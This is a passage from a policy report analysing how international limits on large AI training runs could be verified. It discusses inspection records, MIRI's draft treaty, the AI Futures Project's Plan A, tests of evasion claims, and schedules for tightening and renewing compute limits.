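Suppose a site with 300,000 H100-equivalents runs for 18 months, inspectors later re-run 300 random segments of its work, and re-running any falsified segment exposes it. A secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP would be about 1.8% of the site's total work, and inspectors would have a 99.5% chance of catching it. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would be less than 0.02% of the work, and they would have only about a 5% chance. Preserved records are therefore much better for detecting breaches of a high threshold than a low one, unless inspectors have other evidence of where to look.

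A violator with a hidden building could keep perfect logs at all its declared ones.

The records deter only a party that expects the inspectors to come. Suppose a violator loses 4 if caught but keeps its gain either way, because inspection comes long after the run. If the records would expose it 90% of the time and it believes the fuller agreement has an 80% chance of arriving, its expected loss is 4 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 2.9. If it believes the chance is only 20%, the expected loss falls to about 0.7.

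A party that has already cheated also has a reason to block the fuller agreement. It might prolong the negotiations or demand that inspectors ignore the interim period. The parties could reduce this danger by promising milder treatment to anyone who confesses before inspections begin, though that would also weaken the deterrent against cheating. They would also need a rule for missing files, because if accidental loss is an accepted excuse, guilty parties will destroy their records and claim an accident.

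The same records protect an honest party, which could answer an accusation with files it had committed to before anyone accused it.

### MIRI's draft treaty as a worked example

Scher and colleagues have written the most detailed public draft agreement to limit training runs, though they accept that neither the US nor the Chinese government is worried enough to sign it now.

Under the chip rules, each party must find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and move it into a declared facility within 120 days. A register lists each cluster's location, chip types, serial numbers where available and internal connections, and the party updates it at least every 90 days. Broken chips count as working until inspectors certify their destruction.

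An appendix suggests dealing with the largest clusters first. The times in the last column are the drafters' own, and they assume that chips compute faster than they would at the 40% utilisation used elsewhere in this report.

| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Registered by | Time to reach the prohibited 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10,000 | Day 1 | Less than 1.2 days |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Day 10 | 12 to 1.2 days |
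| 100 to 1,000 | Day 100 | 117 to 12 days |
| 16 to 100 | Year 2 | 2 years to 117 days |

A cluster just below each cut-off could finish several prohibited runs before anyone has to register it. With 990 chips, a violator could complete about eight by day 100. The two-year allowance for the smallest clusters is also hard to reconcile with the treaty's own 120-day deadline. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a staged approach gives states more opportunities to hide chips, but argue that monitors would cover most chips quickly because most are in a few large facilities.

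Preparation would have to start well before the first day, because the drafters want governments to have located clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents, trained inspectors and installed cameras by then. On the day itself, officials would go to the major data centres to stop anyone from removing chips, while aircraft monitored the sites from above. This would require many officials. Hundreds of data centres, and possibly more than a thousand, draw over 10 MW, though not all of them hold AI chips. By comparison, the IAEA monitors just over 700 declared nuclear facilities after more than half a century of practice.

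Inspectors would then stay at the declared sites, with cameras, power meters and limits on the connections between chips. Military and intelligence sites could get more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. This would make the treaty easier for governments to accept, but the sites where a state could best hide a project would get the least human scrutiny. If inspectors couldn't tell what certain chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off, with monitoring to make sure they stayed off. The draft therefore doesn't depend on unbuilt verification technology, but the worse the available technology is, the more useful computing the parties give up.

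#### Inspecting a suspected site

The draft provides for challenge inspections of undeclared sites. The host must admit inspectors within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Nobody could quietly remove thousands of chips in that time, but staff could erase records of what the chips had been doing. Each party would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

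The serious flaw is that either the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory, because they are the council's first members and it decides by consensus. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the drafters modelled the procedure, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. An interim agreement between two rivals could copy that default by giving each side a few inspections a year that the other can't refuse.

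If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring or the surrender of chips before turning to sanctions and force.

#### The path to the full treaty

Another appendix describes a hypothetical route from the present to the full treaty. The United States and China would first issue a joint declaration and promise not to start AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. Next they would set up secure channels, announce large training runs in advance and tell each other every year, in confidence, where their data centres are. They would then test ways of checking chip use while they negotiated. The prohibition on large runs would take effect only in the fourth stage, together with the checks on compliance.

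This sequence avoids an unverified limit, but large runs remain legal while the parties build trust, which makes it a poor choice if the danger is close. The parties could instead adopt a limit during the second stage, when each side would already have the first declarations and advance notices to compare with its own intelligence.

### Plan A and its domestic version

The AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, *AI 2040*, sets out its own plan, "Plan A", as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The two countries coordinate continued research, whereas MIRI wants to stop progress towards superintelligence for as long as safety requires, perhaps decades.

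Under Plan A, auditors would work in declared data centres, called white sites, and in chip factories. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a member of the team, says that the United States could be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were under audit, and that China would have similar confidence about American chips.

The remaining 1.5% is still enough for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. With a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents and China holding a tenth of it, 1.5% of China's stock is about 30,000, which could finish the run in about 97 days. The same percentage of the American stock is about 216,000, which could finish it in two weeks. A hidden cluster would still be small compared with the legal ones, so it would matter less under a plan that lets declared projects advance than under one that stops them.

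Plan A does not try to control ordinary computers. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites the plan's estimate that training one leading model on phones and personal computers would take 5–10% of all those in the world. No government could organise that in secret. The estimate would no longer hold if a far more efficient algorithm reduced the computing that leading models need. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that if both governments had such an algorithm, each could secretly run superintelligent systems on hidden chips.

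In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman disputes the claim that such a system works without trust, because the parties would still have to trust the first declarations, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and the rules for classifying work. He adds that, by the project's own assessment, many essential systems don't exist yet. His objection is stronger against a first-day agreement, because the parties would have almost nothing but the declarations to rely on.

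In the scenario, the international deal comes before serious domestic regulation. Lifland and colleagues now think it may be better to regulate domestically first. They believe the US government could impose their proposed pause and computing quotas on American companies with almost no preparation. They also argue that a US slowdown would slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to copy and fewer new methods to steal.

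Their preferred end point is a limit on risk, set by outside assessors, for example a maximum 1% chance per month that a company causes an existential catastrophe. A company at that limit for a year would run a total risk of about 11%, which shows how hard it would be to choose an acceptable number. They admit that such assessments are subjective and that a malicious or incompetent government could misuse them.

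Starting with domestic audits would give the United States trained auditors and years of company records before it had to show anything to China. But these audits would reveal nothing new about Chinese training runs, and China would have little reason to trust auditors who answered to the American government.

### Testing claims about evasion

Arguments over an unverified limit will depend on claims that somebody could hide a run in a particular way. Daley proposes that the parties test such claims jointly. They could, for example, install electric heaters with the power draw of 1,000 chips in an ordinary building and see whether a team using outside methods could find the building. The public report would give the success rate but leave out details that could help someone evade the limit.

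Even a small series of tests would be better than guessing. If searchers found 14 of 20 dummy sites, the true detection rate would probably lie between about 46% and 88%. That range is wide, but it would rule out the claims that such sites are undetectable and that nobody could hide one.

Participants would still learn things the public didn't. A government that saw its rival miss six sites would know something about how to hide another, and a searcher might hold back its best methods to keep them secret. Neutral scientists could run the riskiest tests and tell the governments only the overall detection rate.

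### Margins, duration and renewal

Three numbers determine how low a limit must start to allow for better algorithms:

starting limit = dangerous level today ÷ (yearly gain in efficiency)^(years in force)

If danger began at 10²⁶ FLOP and efficiency tripled each year, an 18-month limit would have to start at about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP if efficiency rose tenfold each year. The parties would need a further margin because the dangerous level is uncertain; Scher compares it to a cliff edge in fog.

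The two sides could also start with a higher limit and lower it automatically, by about 9% a month in the slower case or 17% in the faster one. The reductions would go ahead unless both sides agreed to stop them, whereas the MIRI draft lets either side block a lasting change. A run could then be legal when it began but illegal by the time it ended. Applying the limit in force on the run's start date would solve this, provided that developers registered the date in advance.

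The MIRI draft has no end date. A party may leave on 12 months' notice, but it must first give up or disable its AI clusters. A state that leaves to train a prohibited model is unlikely to do that. The draft cites North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a warning. A 12-month notice period also makes little sense in an agreement meant to last 18 months.

A more workable interim agreement might run for 18 months and then renew automatically every six months unless a party gave 90 days' notice, as the Chemical Weapons Convention requires for withdrawal. The limit would have to apply throughout the notice period, because otherwise a party with 100,000 chips could give notice and complete three runs of 10²⁶ FLOP before formally leaving.

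Each renewal would need to lower the limit, by a factor of about 1.7 for every six months if training efficiency triples yearly. Renewal could also depend on progress towards real checks, such as opening a first data centre to inspectors. If a deadline were missed, the parties might shorten the next renewal to three months, since cancelling the whole limit would punish everyone. Without some such pressure, a government that benefited from weak checks could keep renewing and never finish the talks.
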